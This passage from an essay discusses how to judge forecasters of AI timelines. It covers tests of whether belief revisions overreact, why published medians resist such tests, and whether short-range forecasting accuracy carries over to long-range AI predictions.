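The movement is 0.25, while uncertainty has risen by 0.01. The forecaster has changed their mind twice and knows no more than before. A rational person could easily do the same, even though it looks like overreaction. Suppose that in January the June evidence was equally likely to bring the forecast to 0.1 or 0.7, and that from 0.1 there was a one in five chance of news that would raise it to 0.5 and a four in five chance of news that would reduce it to zero. At each of these steps, the average of the possible new forecasts equals the current forecast, as it should, and a rational forecaster would fall to 0.1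 and then rise to 0.5 one time in ten.

The equality holds only on average, so a single path counts as evidence only if it is extreme. By Augenblick and Rabin's limits, a rational forecaster who starts at 0.4 and eventually learns the answer has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.6, which is ten times the movement in this path. For collections of forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take twelve paths like this one, preferably about unrelated events.

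With enough data, the test does find problems. In a set of forecasts by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. On a large sports betting exchange, the two were almost equal. Too much movement suggests people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little suggests they cling to their first opinion.

Published AI timelines are mostly medians, which don't work for this purpose. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of changing expected values could come from a rational person, because nobody can tell whether a change is too large without knowing how uncertain the person was. Medians have a similar problem. Someone who gives AI a 49% chance of arriving within ten years and a 51% chance of taking more than a century can move their median by ninety years after shifting just two percentage points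 of probability.

The question being forecast must also stay the same. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters made a different assumption from the one its documents implied. Forecasters could make their revisions testable by publishing, at every update, their probabilities that the same few events will happen by the same fixed dates. Even then, a good result would show only that they respond sensibly to news. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 3% chance every month until it happens shows no excess movement.

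### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

The main objection to relying on any of these records is that people who predict next year's test scores well may be no better at predicting when AI will transform the world. The best evidence for this is Epoch AI's comparison, in which people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected it later. Their scores therefore gave no reason to trust one timeline over the other. Epoch AI uses Lifland and Ege Erdil to illustrate how two people can expect similar test results but be decades apart on AGI, because one thinks the tests measure progress towards it and the other doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link in the tournament between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views about risks up to 2100.

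That lack of a link is fairly weak evidence. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, which most competent people forecast well, and few had anything to do with AI. Levermore looked for research on whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long-range forecasting, and found no evidence either way.

Forecasters can turn one long forecast into a series of short ones. AI 2027 did this, and the results of its early predictions about coding and revenue showed how far to adjust the later ones. A milestone expected in 2027 is now a short-range question. This method works as long as each step is measurable and people agree that it leads to the next. It doesn't help with the final step, from high benchmark scores and fast coding to AI that outdoes experts at nearly everything, because nobody has practice predicting that.

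Alexander defends even poor forecasts because people who hear only "we don't know" tend to pick whichever date suits them, as Ord's minister did. In 2023 he advised planning for transformative AI in 10 to 40 years, with a wide margin for error on either side. If the AI Futures Project is right, transformative AI will arrive before 2033, the start of that range.

The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, when researchers can check whether people who forecast well over three years also did so over eight. One question is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one, because both groups thought a yes was unlikely.
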